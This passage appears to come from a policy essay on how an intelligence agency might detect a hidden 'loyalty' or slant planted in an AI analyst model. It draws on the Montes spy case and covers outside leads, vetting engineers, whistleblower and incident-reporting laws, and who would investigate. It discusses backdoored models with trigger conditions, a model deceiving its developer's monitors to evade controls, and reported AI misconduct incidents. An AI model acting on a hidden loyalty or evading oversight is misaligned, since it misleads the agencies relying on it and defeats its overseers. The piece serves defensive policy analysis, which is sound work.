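An AI company can still redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research and not loyalty, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. Much like readers of the censored official review of the Montes case, METR's readers can see the conclusions but not enough evidence to check them.

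### Leads from outside

The DIA identified Montes after it received clues from outside, and an agency with a disloyal model may also depend on outside clues. An employee of the developer might report that a colleague had altered the training data. A defector from a foreign intelligence service might describe the operation, or somebody might steal a document that describes it. Another laboratory might notice that the model behaves strangely when a conversation turns to Havana.

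A lead would narrow the search. In the earlier example, testers who knew neither the beneficiary nor the condition needed 100,000 conversations. If a defector told them that the beneficiary was Cuba, they would need 2,000, and if he also told them the condition, they would need 20. They could also rerun the agency's stored work from the relevant weeks to learn how much slanted analysis the model had already produced.

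Outsiders have already helped to find misconduct by AI models. The UK AI Security Institute found the incident in its own tests of Mythos 5 that July, and preparing transcripts for METR led to the discovery of the January break-in.

Leads have a limit that did not apply to Montes. Nobody plans an accidental slant, so only testing can find it.

### Vetting and protecting the people who build models

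Employees are the most likely source of a lead about a loyalty planted in a model, but they are also best placed to plant one. The government vets contractors' employees who need access to classified information, and cleared companies must run insider-threat programs. But most of a commercial model's training happens in an ordinary office before any agency buys it, and the engineers who select training text there usually don't need a clearance.

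Extending clearances to all such engineers would be expensive and shut out many foreign researchers, and Montes passed every investigation anyway. A developer could instead require two people to approve each change to the training data and keep a permanent record of who they were. This would make it harder for one person to plant a loyalty in the model, and investigators could check leads against the record, as they did with the DIA's travel vouchers.

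California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who happens to notice odd training data. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed somebody had broken a law. New York has a general law that protects workers who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

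Federal law also protects people who work on intelligence contracts from reprisal for reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. This protection is a better fit because an inspector general can read classified summaries, which a state official usually cannot.

### The duty to report, and who would investigate

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

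These deadlines are much shorter than the 81 days in Philadelphia, but the false tip would probably not have counted. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A slanted summary would rarely qualify unless a model with a hidden loyalty was also deceiving its developer's monitors and the stakes were very high. An agency that wants to hear about smaller faults in its AI analyst should require those reports in the contract.

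The state laws may not last in their present form. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill, partly because it would have overridden so much state law.

If a foreign service had recruited an engineer to plant a loyalty in the model, the FBI would presumably lead the investigation, as it did with Montes. The agency's inspector general could examine how it had bought and used the model, and government testing institutes could help examine the model itself. An accidental slant has no obvious investigator. The developer knows the model best but has a commercial interest in what an investigation finds. METR is investigating Anthropic's four break-ins because the company agreed to it, but another developer could decline. That investigation will initially last eight weeks, and METR has access to transcripts and to employees who may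 share confidential information.

An agency might not have to tell the FBI about an AI model that only slants its summaries. The law requires an immediate referral when classified information may have reached a foreign power. That duty plainly covered Montes, who gave Havana secrets for sixteen years. The model may never disclose a secret to anyone, so the agency could treat the problem as a software fault and send it back to the developer.
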